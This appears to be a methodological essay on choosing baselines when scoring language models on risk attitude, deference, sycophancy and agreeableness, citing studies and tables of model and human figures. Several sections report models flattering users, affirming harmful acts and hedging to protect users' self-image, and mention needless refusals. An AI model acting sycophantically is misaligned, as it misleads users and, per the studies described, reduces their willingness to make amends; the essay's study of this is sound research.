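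In a typical task, respondents choose between a sure amount, which varies from 5 to 15 tokens, and a gamble with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing. The gamble's expected value, its average payoff over many plays, is 0.5 × 20 = 10 tokens. A respondent's certainty equivalent is the sure amount they find exactly as attractive as the gamble. Risk-neutral respondents always take the option with the higher expected value, so their certainty equivalent is 10 tokens. It is lower for risk-averse respondents and higher for risk-seeking ones.

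Risk neutrality is a criterion in the sense used earlier, because it stays at 10 however other people or models choose. Departing from it can still be sensible. Someone who prefers a sure $900,000 to a 50% chance of $2 million gives up $100,000 in expected value, but the second million would probably improve their life much less than the first.

### Risk-averse, yet bolder than most people

Suppose a model's certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble is 9. The human and pool figures below are invented.

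| Baseline | Comparison | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutrality | 9 against 10 | slightly risk-averse |
| Human adults (mean 7, SD 1.5) | z = +1.3, 91st percentile | more risk-seeking than most people |
| Model pool (mean 9.5, SD 0.25) | z = −2.0, 2nd percentile | unusually cautious for a model |

The model is probably more willing to take risks than a bank's human advisers, but a bank that read only the first line might expect it to be more cautious.

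*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar with the bomb risk game. The player decides how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box pays the same amount, but one hides a bomb that wipes out the winnings. Opening k boxes pays k with a probability of (100 − k)/100, so the expected payoff is highest at 50 boxes. DeepSeek and Qwen mostly opened 50, the risk-neutral choice, so they were less risk-averse than the human players, while GPT and Llama were more risk-averse.

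The classification of GPT and Llama depends less on the choice of baseline than that of DeepSeek and Qwen. If people are risk-averse in a task, a model that is more cautious than they are must also be risk-averse by the fixed benchmark, but a less cautious model could be risk-averse, neutral or risk-seeking.

The way a model handles ties can also affect the benchmark. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between the 20-token gamble and a sure amount, which rose one token at a time. At 10 tokens, the two options have the same expected value. A risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount in a tie switches between 9 and 10, so its estimated certainty equivalent is about 9.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's is 9.50, and a tester who compared it with 10 would wrongly call the model slightly risk-averse.

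### Why the two kinds of measure need separate norms

The best human reference for both kinds of measure is *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017). Its participants, 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36, spent a day at a study centre in Basel or Berlin. They completed 22 self-report measures of risk attitude, nine measures from eight tasks (seven of which paid real money), and eight measures of how often they did risky things such as smoking. The table shows the average correlations within and between these groups of measures.

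| | Self-report | Tasks | Frequency of risky activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | .20 | .06 | .13 |
| Tasks | .06 | .08 | .03 |
| Frequency of risky activities | .13 | .03 | .18 |

With a correlation of .06 between self-report and tasks, someone one standard deviation above average on a questionnaire should be only 0.06 standard deviations above average on a task, or at about the 52nd percentile instead of the 84th. A tester who finds that a model takes more gambles than 90% of people therefore can't conclude that it has a bolder attitude to risk than 90% of people. Even scores on two different tasks are barely correlated, so norms for the bomb game can't be used to score lottery choices.

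Measurement noise explains only part of this. When 109 participants repeated the tests six months later, their new scores correlated with their original scores at .68 on average for self-reports and .46 for tasks. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation of .06 to about .11 (.06 / √(.68 × .46)). *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, also found that task scores are considerably less stable than self-reports.

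Frey and colleagues suggest that people answer different questionnaires by recalling the same episodes from their lives, whereas the strategy they use in a task depends on its format and instructions. The tasks' payoffs may also have been too small for participants to care about. If people do answer questionnaires from memory, a model's self-report is hard to interpret, because a model has no history of skiing or smoking to recall.

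Adults tend to become less willing to take risks as they age, so a model will probably look more cautious compared with this younger group than with adults of all ages.

### How 56 models did on the same instruments

Meyer and colleagues gave their 56 models 21 questionnaire scales and three tasks from this battery. Response bias can affect tasks as well as questionnaires. Suppose option B is the gamble in one problem and the sure amount in the next. A respondent who likes risk picks B and then A, while one who likes the label B picks B both times.

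The models' mean absolute response bias was 0.51 on the risk instruments and 0.30 on the Big Five. Across both kinds of instrument, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.99 for individual models and averaged 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight ones. The average human profile had a bias of 0.09. Meyer and colleagues suggest that models show more bias on risk instruments because their training data contains less about them than about personality tests.

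These figures are probably the full gap between a model's forward-only and reverse-only scores, with each instrument rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The b in the earlier equation is half that gap and couldn't exceed 0.5 on that scale. If the figures are the full gap, a model's two scores on a risk instrument typically differ by half the scale.

Reliability also dropped on tasks where the risky option changed label or position, as it did on the balanced scales described earlier. On one task, Cronbach's alpha fell to −.52. A negative alpha means that models that took the gamble in some problems tended to avoid it in others, as they would if they were following a label.

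The 0.51 is based on only nine of the 24 instruments, those with the reverse-keyed items or problems needed to estimate the bias: four sensation-seeking scales, three impulsivity scales and two of the tasks. Nobody can separate the bias from the trait on the other 15, so those scores deserve more suspicion.

One of the two tasks is also ambiguous, because the risky option was in one position when the gambles involved gains and in the other when they involved losses. People often avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. A model that copied this pattern would keep picking the same position, and the analysis would count that as response bias.

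### One model with two risk profiles

Here is an invented model with an average gap of 0.47, slightly smaller than the 0.51 above. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the human norms are also invented.

| Instrument | People: mean (SD) | Forward-only score | z-score | Reverse-only score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrill-seeking | 0.60 (0.25) | 0.90 | +1.2 | 0.35 | −1.0 |
| Impulsivity | 0.40 (0.15) | 0.58 | +1.2 | 0.22 | −1.2 |
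| Share of gambles taken | 0.40 (0.20) | 0.80 | +2.0 | 0.30 | −0.5 |

A tester who used only forward-keyed items would describe a reckless model, and one who used only reverse-keyed items would describe a careful one.

The fixed benchmark doesn't show whether the model is risk-seeking, because the result depends on the order of the options. If the gamble has the higher expected value in half of the lottery problems for each order, a risk-neutral respondent takes it 50% of the time. By that standard, the model is risk-seeking when the gamble is option B (taken 80% of the time) and risk-averse when it is option A (30%).

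The average of the two halves, 55%, can't show whether the model is close to risk-neutral, because a model that always picked B would average 50%. A tester who saw only that average would report that the model was perfectly risk-neutral, even though it had ignored the payoffs. Reporting both halves avoids this mistake. Counting how often the model chose the option with the higher expected value also helps, since a model that always picked B would do so only about half the time.

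### Models that calculate

The label problem seems much smaller in models that reason before they answer. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States and with an imaginary player who always maximises expected payoff. The order of the options had almost no effect on the choices of reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, but it strongly influenced conversational models such as GPT-4.1. Meyer and colleagues gave the proprietary models the risk instruments with reasoning switched off, so their results may not apply to the same models with reasoning switched on.

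Mikaelson and colleagues found similar stability in three of the four frontier models that they tested most thoroughly. Changing the order, wording or answer format moved the certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 by less than 0.2 tokens. Claude Opus 5's moved by 0.95 tokens when the order changed, and by 1.46 depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or in separate conversations. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures measure variation, so higher values mean less stability.)

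They suspect that the stable models simply calculate the expected value. Earlier OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt asked them to explain their reasoning or showed all the sure amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier. If so, a steady 9.5 mainly shows that the model can do the arithmetic and reveals little about its attitude to risk.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were both more cautious when more money was at stake, which a test using only small gambles would have missed. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when a gamble's expected value was $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less than the expected value to avoid the gamble. For Claude Sonnet 5, that discount rose from 10% to 24%.

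### Published verdicts and their baselines

Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are generally more risk-neutral, using expected value as the baseline. Against human norms, the same trend would probably read as models becoming more risk-seeking than people, who tend to be risk-averse. Four of their nine models show how much the verdict also depends on whom the model is choosing for:

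| Model | Certainty equivalent, choosing for itself | Choosing for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |

When Opus 5 chooses for itself, its result is only 0.4 tokens below the neutral 9.5. Changing the order of the options causes a larger shift than that, so this is weak evidence that the model is risk-averse. The evidence is much stronger when Opus 5 chooses for a human, where the gap is 1.5 tokens.

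Norms from the nine models would hide this change. Opus 5's z-score in that pool is −1.4 when it chooses for itself and −1.3 when it chooses for a human. Some of the other models also became more cautious, which lowered the pool's mean and doubled its standard deviation.

Human norms suit the second column best, because the models' task was to estimate what the person would prefer. If people's certainty equivalents average about 7, GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.50 is a poor estimate, even if it is risk-neutral.

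Mikaelson and colleagues also describe Claude Opus 5.5 as extremely risk-averse because it often refused to choose. But a model might refuse because it objects to gambling with someone else's money or to the test itself, so a refusal shouldn't be counted as choosing the sure amount. The refusal rate should be reported alongside the certainty equivalent as a separate result.

Other studies use people as the baseline. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1-mini were more risk-averse than human participants in lottery games. If those participants were risk-averse themselves, the models were also risk-averse compared with someone who simply maximizes expected value.

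The conclusion in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) is less secure. In its betting task, o4-mini and DeepSeek staked around 90% regardless of the odds, which the paper interprets as the strongest risk-taking tendency among the models. If the odds always favoured the bettor, staking as much as possible would maximise the expected payoff, and these two models would be risk-neutral rather than risk-seeking.

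Ge and colleagues report both baselines, a payoff maximiser and people. Reasoning models' choices correlated with the payoff maximiser's at .86 to 1, while people's correlated with them at only .14. No frontier model's choices correlated with people's above .42. These correlations measure whether choices rise and fall together as the lotteries and their presentation change, so they don't show who takes more risk overall. The figure for people is probably low partly because the lotteries were of a kind that brings out human departures from expected value.

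Bini, Cong and colleagues report that models' answers in preference tasks become more human-like as the models get larger or more advanced. This is partly compatible with the trend towards risk neutrality, despite the apparent contradiction, because Ge and colleagues found that larger models tended to resemble both people and the payoff maximiser more closely than smaller ones did.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that risk attitude has become a reproducible, intrinsic property of current models. Its tasks include steering a drone through uncertain winds and allocating investments. A model that kept the same attitude in both would be more consistent than people, whose scores on different tasks barely correlate. But a model would look just as consistent if it calculated expected payoffs in both tasks or favoured the option in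 a particular position. Shuffling the options and raising the stakes would help distinguish these explanations.

### Does alignment training make models cautious?

The claim that training a model to be ethical makes it more risk-averse goes back to *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024). Ouyang, Yun and Zheng fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be harmless, helpful and honest. Their baseline was the same model before this training, when most of its answers about its own attitude to risk were risk-neutral. Afterwards, 98% were risk-averse.

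They also asked how much of $10 the model would put into an asset with equal chances of doubling the investment or losing it. The trained model invested less, but the fixed benchmark can't classify either version because the expected gain is zero for any amount, so a risk-neutral investor would be equally happy to invest nothing or everything. The result supports the claim that the model is more cautious than before, but doesn't show whether it is more cautious than people.

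The shift also appeared when the model divided money between a stock fund and government bonds, and it persisted when the model was told to love risk, so a habit of picking one label probably doesn't fully explain it. Still, the evidence comes from one small model from 2023 and one training recipe. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) raises a separate problem, finding that models trained on human preferences fitted standard formulas for risk attitude less well than models trained only to follow instructions. If the formula fits badly, the risk aversion estimated from it doesn't mean much.

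OpenAI's full-size models have moved in the opposite direction from Ouyang and colleagues' model. Their certainty equivalents for the 20-token gamble rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, although OpenAI trained all of them to be helpful and safe. Training in mathematical reasoning may explain the rise. In Ge and colleagues' paired comparisons of open models, it moved models towards expected value, while other parts of training had little effect.

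Alignment training could still explain why frontier models become more cautious as the stakes rise. Mikaelson and colleagues consider this possibility but point out that people behave the same way, so the models may have learned the pattern from human text. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could test the same model before and after alignment training, at several stakes and with the options in both orders.

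## Is the model unusually deferent?

Suppose a user tells a chatbot they have decided to leave college one semester early to start an online business, and asks whether that's a good move. The chatbot might avoid the question and list some things to think about. It might call the plan exciting because the user plainly wants to hear that. Or it might first assess the plan as bad, then partly revise that assessment in response to the user's reasons. All of these could count as deference, but they need different tests and norm groups.

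| Meaning of deference | What the tester measures | Possible baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding judgement | Whether the model keeps to the request and leaves the judging to the user | People who answer requests for a living |
| Sycophancy | How often the model takes the user's side | People who reply to the same messages |
| Taking advice | How far the model moves its estimate towards somebody else's | People who get the same advice, or the weight that the adviser's accuracy justifies |

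### Withholding judgement

The Deference scale in Contreras's questionnaire is meant to measure the first of these. The 25 models he tested scored between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.32, and he concludes that every model rejects a deferential description of itself.

The items only partly support that conclusion. Agreement lowers the score on all 26 of them, so the models got low scores by agreeing with statements. Some statements describe the opposite of deference, such as suggesting a better method when the user hasn't asked for one. Others describe any competent assistant, such as matching the length of a reply to the complexity of the question. One seems to be scored backwards, because a model that says it withholds its judgement, by agreeing that it presents information as objective and not as its own stance, loses Deference points.

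The statements closest to the everyday meaning of deference are on the Responsiveness scale. They include deferring to the user's approach when another would work better, and voicing agreement with an opinion the model doesn't share. This can happen because factor analysis groups the statements first and the researcher names the groups afterwards. A tester who wants to know whether a model claims to stand up to users should read its answers to those statements and ignore the scale names.

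Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest Deference score of the 25 models in the pool, with a z-score of +1.61. Its raw score of 1.98 means that its average answer to the 26 statements was 4.02, or "agree". The average model's answer was about 4.54, halfway between "agree" and "strongly agree". So Haiku scored as the most deferent because it agreed a little less strongly than the others with statements that mostly describe good habits. A model that avoids the ends of the answer scale would get the same result. A tester can check for this by counting how often the model chooses 1 or 5 on unrelated items.

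Contreras's human raters judged whether the AI "deferred to the user rather than offering its own judgment". Their ratings correlated with the self-reports at −.10, with a confidence interval from −.54 to .23. The ratings have a reliability of only .31, so a second set like the first would probably rank the models quite differently. Even a perfect questionnaire should correlate with such ratings at no more than about .55.

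| Model | Self-report z-score | Human rating z-score | Human rating × .31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.61 | −1.16 | −0.36 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −1.07 | +1.51 | +0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.86 | −2.50 | −0.78 |

The last column is the best guess at what new raters would find. Gemini has the lowest human rating in the pool, but the best guess for it is less than one standard deviation below average.

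The language models that Contreras used as judges also agreed poorly on deference. Their ratings correlated with one another at .32 on average, compared with .83 for guardedness. He suggests that what counts as deferring depends on conversational norms. If a user plans to boil an expensive steak, and the reply explains how but adds that searing would taste better, one rater could reasonably call that deferring and another could call it offering judgement.

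By the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of .80 would take about nine times as many ratings, or some 330 per model. At Contreras's rates, that comes to about $3,400 for the pool, before platform fees. A more concrete question, such as whether the reply said that the user's plan was a bad idea, would probably be cheaper because raters should find it easier to agree on the answer.

### Which people have users?

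A human norm for these items is hard to establish because most people don't have users. A tester could replace "user" with "customer" or "client", but most people would then have to guess how they would behave in a job they have never done. Pharmacists, librarians, call-centre agents and financial advisers answer requests all day, so they are a more suitable norm group.

But these jobs reward different behaviour. A call-centre agent may have to follow a script, while a financial adviser should sometimes contradict clients. Suppose raters use a five-point scale to score how much people defer when asked to. Agents average 3.4 and advisers 2.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 (invented figures). A model that scores 2.9 has a z-score of −1.0 against the agents and +1.0 against the advisers.

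The norm group should match the model's job. A refund chatbot should be compared with customer service agents who handle refunds. A general-purpose assistant does several kinds of work, so a tester should divide its requests by type and compare each type with the people who normally handle it. People in general are the right norm only if the tester wants to know how the model differs from whoever the user would otherwise have asked, such as a friend.

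Rated replies work better for this comparison than a reworded questionnaire, because some items have no equivalent in other jobs. For instance, a call-centre agent on the phone doesn't organise answers under headings.

### People and models answering the same messages

Models are easier to compare with people on sycophancy, because people can reply to the same messages. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a framework for this called ELEPHANT, which defines social sycophancy as protecting the user's "face", or desired self-image, too much. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), which applies the framework to relationship advice, explains that a model can do this by giving undeserved praise or holding back a correction.

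In the ELEPHANT study, Cheng and colleagues gave eight models 3,027 personal questions that people had already answered. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o labelled each answer for four behaviours, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators more than 83% of the time.

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 76% | 22% |
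| Hedges, or suggests instead of telling | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only ways of coping, not ways of changing the situation | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

The abstract summarises these results as models preserving face "47% more than humans", but that figure is the average gap in percentage points. The models did these things about two and a half times as often as people.

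The hedging row is close to Contreras's idea of withholding judgement, and on this measure the models look very deferent. But differences in answer length could explain part of every gap. One reassuring or tentative sentence may be enough for an answer to get the label, and a long answer has more room for one than a two-line reply.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) used a simpler measure: whether a reply explicitly affirms what the user did or plans to do. The study tested eleven models on three sets of messages.

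| Messages | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | "48% higher" than people | 39% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community blamed the poster | 51% | 0% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 47% | no baseline given |

The "48% higher" in the first row is ambiguous. With a baseline of 39%, models affirmed users about 58% of the time if the increase is relative, or about 87% if it is in percentage points. Percentage points are more likely, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the baseline. Reports of such results should give both the models' rate and the baseline.

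### What the human baseline contains

The human rate in the second row is 0% because of how Cheng and colleagues selected posts, and doesn't measure how people behave. The posts come from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and the study chose ones where the community's verdict was yes. Individual readers don't always share that verdict. If three in ten readers sided with the typical poster (an invented figure), a model that did so 51% of the time would be 21 points above the average reader instead of 51.

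The choice of baseline matters because models vary so much. In the ELEPHANT study, which used posts from the same forum, models sided with the poster in 18% to 65% of the cases where the crowd had blamed the poster. All of them are sycophantic compared with a baseline of 0%, but the best would be less sycophantic than an ordinary reader if the baseline were 30%. The *Science* paper refers to supplementary checks that its result is robust to the choice of baseline, but the most direct check would be to have several hundred people judge the posts alone, without seeing the votes.

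A model that blamed everybody would get a perfect score on posts of this kind, so a test also needs posts in which the poster was not at fault. The ELEPHANT study includes 2,000 of them.

The 39% for advice requests was measured on an unusual group. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint) explains that the human answers are top-voted Reddit replies and advice from professional columnists, and that they probably reflect American norms. Readers vote for replies they find sharp or entertaining, columnists are paid to have opinions, and neither group has to see the person again. Friends might well affirm more than 39% of the time, in which case the models would look less unusual by comparison.

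The rate also ignores replies that neither affirm nor reject the user's action. The median number of replies counted was 885 of 3,027 for advice requests and 1,432 of 6,560 for harmful acts, and it varied by model. A model that affirms 80 users, contradicts 20 and stays neutral with the other 2,927 gets a rate of 80%. Each model is in effect scored on its own selection of messages, as happens when models skip questionnaire items. The preprint reports that its findings hold when implicit affirmation is also counted, so this problem affects comparisons between models more than the overall gap.

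Finally, the baseline doesn't show how much people differ from one another, because it combines answers from many people, most of whom presumably answered only a few questions. An average of 39% could mean that everyone affirms 39% of the time, or that 39% of people always affirm and the rest never do. A model at 87% would be far outside the human range in the first case and within it in the second. Supporting a claim such as "more sycophantic than 95% of people" would require a group in which each person has answered perhaps fifty of the same messages.

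The gap on advice requests remains despite these problems, and the two studies agree on its direction. But the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Developers have worked on sycophancy since the withdrawn GPT-4o update, so the size of the gap needs to be measured again.

A model that matches the human rate could still be harmful. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one were afterwards about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends. In a separate experiment, telling participants that a reply came from a person instead of an AI made no significant difference to these judgements. Flattery from people seems to do the same harm, which is a reason to set a fixed limit as well as a human norm.

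### The best model in a poor field

Some sycophancy tests have no human answers to compare with the models' answers. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small open models on 4,950 messages in which a user states an opinion and asks whether the model agrees. Full agreement scores 1, partial agreement 0.5 and disagreement 0. Average scores ranged from 0.12 for OLMo 3 7B to 1.00 for Qwen 3 0.6B.

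OLMo is clearly the least sycophantic of the 13 on this test. We don't know whether it agrees more or less often than people do, because some of the opinions are presumably reasonable and people would agree with those too.

The ELEPHANT results show that a ranking of models can be misleading. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of the eight models overall, but it still scored significantly higher than people on all four behaviours in the table of advice questions.

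A z-score hides any fault that the whole pool shares, including this one. Suppose five models affirm users 62%, 80%, 85%, 88% and 90% of the time. The first has a z-score of −1.7 in this pool, so it looks independent-minded. Compared with people, who affirm users 39% of the time, it does so 23 points too often.

Rankings can also change with the test. Cheng and colleagues point out that SycEval, another sycophancy benchmark, ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash most sycophantic. Perhaps a model can readily drop a correct answer under pressure without flattering people who ask for advice, or perhaps the two tests simply differ in their prompts and scoring. Either way, a low rank on one test is not evidence of a low rank on the other.

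SycEval separates cases where a model switches to a correct answer from cases where it switches to a wrong one. This is clearly better than counting every switch as sycophancy, since a model should change its answer when the user is right.

### How much weight advice deserves

When the answer is a number, a tester can measure exactly how far a model gives way. The model makes an estimate, hears someone else's, and then gives a final one:

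weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the model first estimates a bridge at 200 metres, the user says 300 and the model revises its estimate to 230, it has given the user's advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully.

The right weight depends on how accurate both sides are. Suppose that neither estimate is systematically too high or too low, that their errors are independent, and that these have standard deviations s for the model and a for the adviser. With a weight of w on the advice, the final estimate has an error variance of

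(1 − w)² × s² + w² × a²

which is smallest when

w = s² / (s² + a²)

Two equally accurate parties should average their estimates. If the model's typical error is 5 metres and the user's is 20, the model should give the user's estimate a weight of 5² / (5² + 20²), or about 0.06. The formula gives too much weight to advice that repeats the model's own mistake, as can happen when the model and the user learned the same myth.

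Now suppose that the model actually gives this user's advice a weight of 0.24. The norms below are invented.

| Baseline | Comparison | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| People (mean 0.30, SD 0.15) | z = −0.4 | slightly less deferent than average |
| Model pool (mean 0.18, SD 0.03) | z = +2.0 | unusually deferent for a model |
| Right weight for this adviser | 0.24 against 0.06 | gives way four times too much |

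The comparison with people is the least useful here, because people know less about bridges than the model does. Someone with a typical error of 20 metres should give the same advice a weight of 0.5. The average person gives it only 0.30, and so is too stubborn. The model gives it 0.24, which is still too yielding given how much more it knows. Human norms suit this test only where people and the model are about equally accurate.

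The average weight can also mislead. Suppose a model with a typical error of 10 gets advice from three people whose typical errors are 5, 10 and 20. The right weights for their advice are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A model that gives each of them 0.5 has the right average but doesn't adjust for their accuracy. The tester should vary the adviser's accuracy, tell the model how accurate the adviser is, and check whether the weights change accordingly.

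Changing the source of the advice separates advice-taking from sycophancy. Suppose a stranger and the user have the same track record. If a model gives an estimate a weight of 0.2 when it comes from the stranger and 0.5 when it comes from the user, the extra 0.3 can't be due to accuracy. This version of the test needs no norm group.

A model might give a different number when asked again, even without advice, so the tester should ask for the first estimate several times and average the answers. It's also best to leave out questions where the advice is very close to the first estimate, because they can produce meaningless weights. For example, a model that moves from 100 to 104 after hearing 102 gets a weight of 2.

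### Inferring deference from agreeableness

All of these tests take more work than a questionnaire, so a tester might want to infer deference from an agreeableness score instead. The most direct evidence for this comes from Shah and colleagues' main experiment. They wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had each of their 13 models rate every persona on 40 agreeableness items, half of them reverse-keyed. Each model then replied to the 4,950 opinion messages as each persona.

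In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more often. The correlations ranged from .22 for MiniCPM4 8B to .87 for Llama 3.1 8B. Two other models had weak negative correlations, and GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model, had one of −.48. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with practically everything whatever the persona. (The abstract mentions a difference of up to 2.33 standard deviations between agreeable and disagreeable personas, but the largest in the results tables is 1.28.)

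These correlations don't justify inferring a model's deference from its agreeableness score, because they are between characters played by the same model. They suggest only that writing a kinder character into the prompt will make most of these models agree more. Finding out whether a model that is more agreeable than others also defers more would require comparing different models.

In the published averages for the 13 models, the personas' agreeableness correlates with their sycophancy at .69, but the correlation is −.12 without Qwen 3 0.6B, Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B. Those three models gave the personas fairly similar agreeableness scores, not far above the middle of the scale, where a respondent that agreed with everything would land. The other models' averages were lower. A general tendency to agree could therefore explain both the three models' higher agreeableness and their higher sycophancy.

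The default model is a problem as well. Llama 3.1 scored 0.36 for sycophancy with no persona and only 0.05 on average with one. The regression line for its personas predicts about 0.24 even for a persona with the highest possible agreeableness, which is still below the default model's score. Most of the other models also became less sycophantic when given a persona, though Gemma 3 1B went from 0.37 to 0.59. Shah and colleagues multiply these shifts by one plus the persona's agreeableness, which turns Llama's drop of 0.31 into 0.43, but the plain difference is easier to interpret.

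The answer also depends on which kind of deference the tester means. Shah and colleagues measured agreement with opinions and used keyword matching to classify the replies. The more agreeable models tended to score lower on Contreras's Deference scale. Neither study measured how models weigh advice.

A company that offers many characters on one of the nine models could use the correlations to decide which to test for sycophancy first. It could start with the most agreeable characters, since they are the most likely to be sycophantic, and include the plain assistant in the same test.

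## Reporting a score and keeping the norms current

Nobody can check the claim that a model "is highly agreeable" without knowing what the model is being compared with. The writer may mean that the model scored higher than most people, that it scored higher than most rival models, or only that it chose a lot of 4s and 5s. A reader needs the details in the table below, which uses an invented model that averages 4.50 out of 5 as an example.

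| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and test date | exact dated identifier, September 2026 |
| Items and keying | ten agreeableness items of the 50-item IPIP test, six forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed |
| Prompt | one item per conversation, ten wordings, instruction to answer as an AI system |
| Language and settings | English, temperature 1.0 |
| Unanswered items | none |
| Norm group and its date | people who chose to take the same test online, 2016 to 2018 |
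| Size and sampling | 10,000 complete records, drawn at random from 603,322 |
| Norms | mean 3.76, standard deviation 0.74 |
| Uncertainty of the score | 4.41 to 4.59 (95% interval across the ten wordings) |
| Uncertainty of the norms | mean accurate to about 0.015, bias from self-selection unknown |

The model is invented, but the norms are real and come from *Recovering Nonlinear Functions of Latent Variables* (2026), a statistics paper that drew its sample from the same 603,322 records as Shao and colleagues. The paper reports a mean of 37.59 and a standard deviation of 7.43 for the sum of the ten items. The table shows both divided by ten, which gives the mean and standard deviation of the average item score.

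The row on unanswered items needs only one line. Contreras reports that 99.96% of 258,097 answers were readable and that the refusal rate was below 0.1% for every model. The share of unanswered items was much higher in Shao and colleagues' Big Five data, at 18%, probably mostly because of their "N/A" option.

### Correcting "the model is highly agreeable"

Two sentences can carry the essentials, with the rest of the table in an appendix:

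> In September 2026, the model took the 50-item IPIP test in English and answered every item. It averaged 4.50 out of 5 on the agreeableness items (4.41 to 4.59 across ten prompt wordings), which is 1.0 standard deviation above the average of the volunteers who took the same test online between 2016 and 2018.

The correction drops the word "highly" because that word is hard to justify on this test. The maximum score of 5 is only 1.67 standard deviations above the human mean, a T-score of 67. The maximum z-scores for openness, extraversion and emotional stability are 1.73, 2.25 and 2.41. This supports the earlier suggestion that the ceiling may have held down Shao and colleagues' z-scores for agreeableness.

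The statement also gives no percentile, because a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation would put almost 5% of people above the highest possible score.

The interval of 4.41 to 4.59 accounts only for variation in the prompt's wording. The choice of items isn't included and could easily matter more. For a person, the Cronbach's alpha of .846 in the sample of 10,000 gives a margin of 0.57 points either way. That margin doesn't transfer to a model, because a tester can average away a model's run-to-run noise, but it is a reason to be cautious about the narrower interval.

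### When to give two baselines

Suppose a pool of current models averages 4.45 with a standard deviation of 0.12. The same 4.50 is then only 0.4 standard deviations above the pool's average. A customer who saw only the human comparison might choose this model for its agreeableness, though most of its rivals would have scored about as high. For a general audience, testers should report the human and pool results side by side whenever the two would lead readers to different labels. They should also give the raw gap next to each z-score (here, 0.74 points for the human comparison and 0.05 for the pool).

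Reports on faults that a whole pool can share, such as flattery and needless refusal, should give a human rate or a fixed limit alongside the pool result. A buyer choosing between three products on a harmless trait doesn't need a second baseline.

### What the testing standards ask of norms

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) are the joint work of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). The lecture slides *Norms and Standardized Scores* reproduce the two standards most relevant to published norms.

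Standard 5.8 requires norms to "refer to clearly described populations", which should include the groups that test users will ordinarily want for comparison. Standard 5.9 calls for reporting the population, the sampling procedures and participation rates, any weighting, the dates of testing, descriptive statistics and "the precision of the norms themselves".

The online volunteer sample satisfies most of this list but lacks a participation rate, because the file includes only people who took the test and doesn't record how many others saw it and left. For a pool of models, the equivalent is a list of the models that the tester tried to include but couldn't.

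Pools of models need the most care with precision. Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban (2025) observe in *The GRoNC*, a set of reporting guidelines, that test developers typically ignore the sampling error in their norms. This does no harm with 10,000 people. The guidelines cite a rule of thumb that, for important decisions, 400 respondents per reference population are good and 300 are sufficient. No pool of models comes close to either number, so every z-score should be reported with its standard error.

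The guidelines also distinguish the target population, which a test is meant for, from the reference population, which its scores are compared with. In all three arrangements that Timmerman and colleagues describe as typical, the reference population lies within the target population. Human norms for a model don't fit this pattern, because no model belongs to the group it is compared with. Standard 5.8 arguably still permits the comparison, because users plainly want it, but the report should state that the norm group consists of people.

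### How norms age

Norms describe a population at one time, and populations change. The best-known case is the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores across generations. Pearson, which sells IQ tests, reports that James Flynn estimated the American gain at 0.33 points a year. Publishers bring out harder tests every 15 to 20 years to reset the average to 100, according to Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo*.

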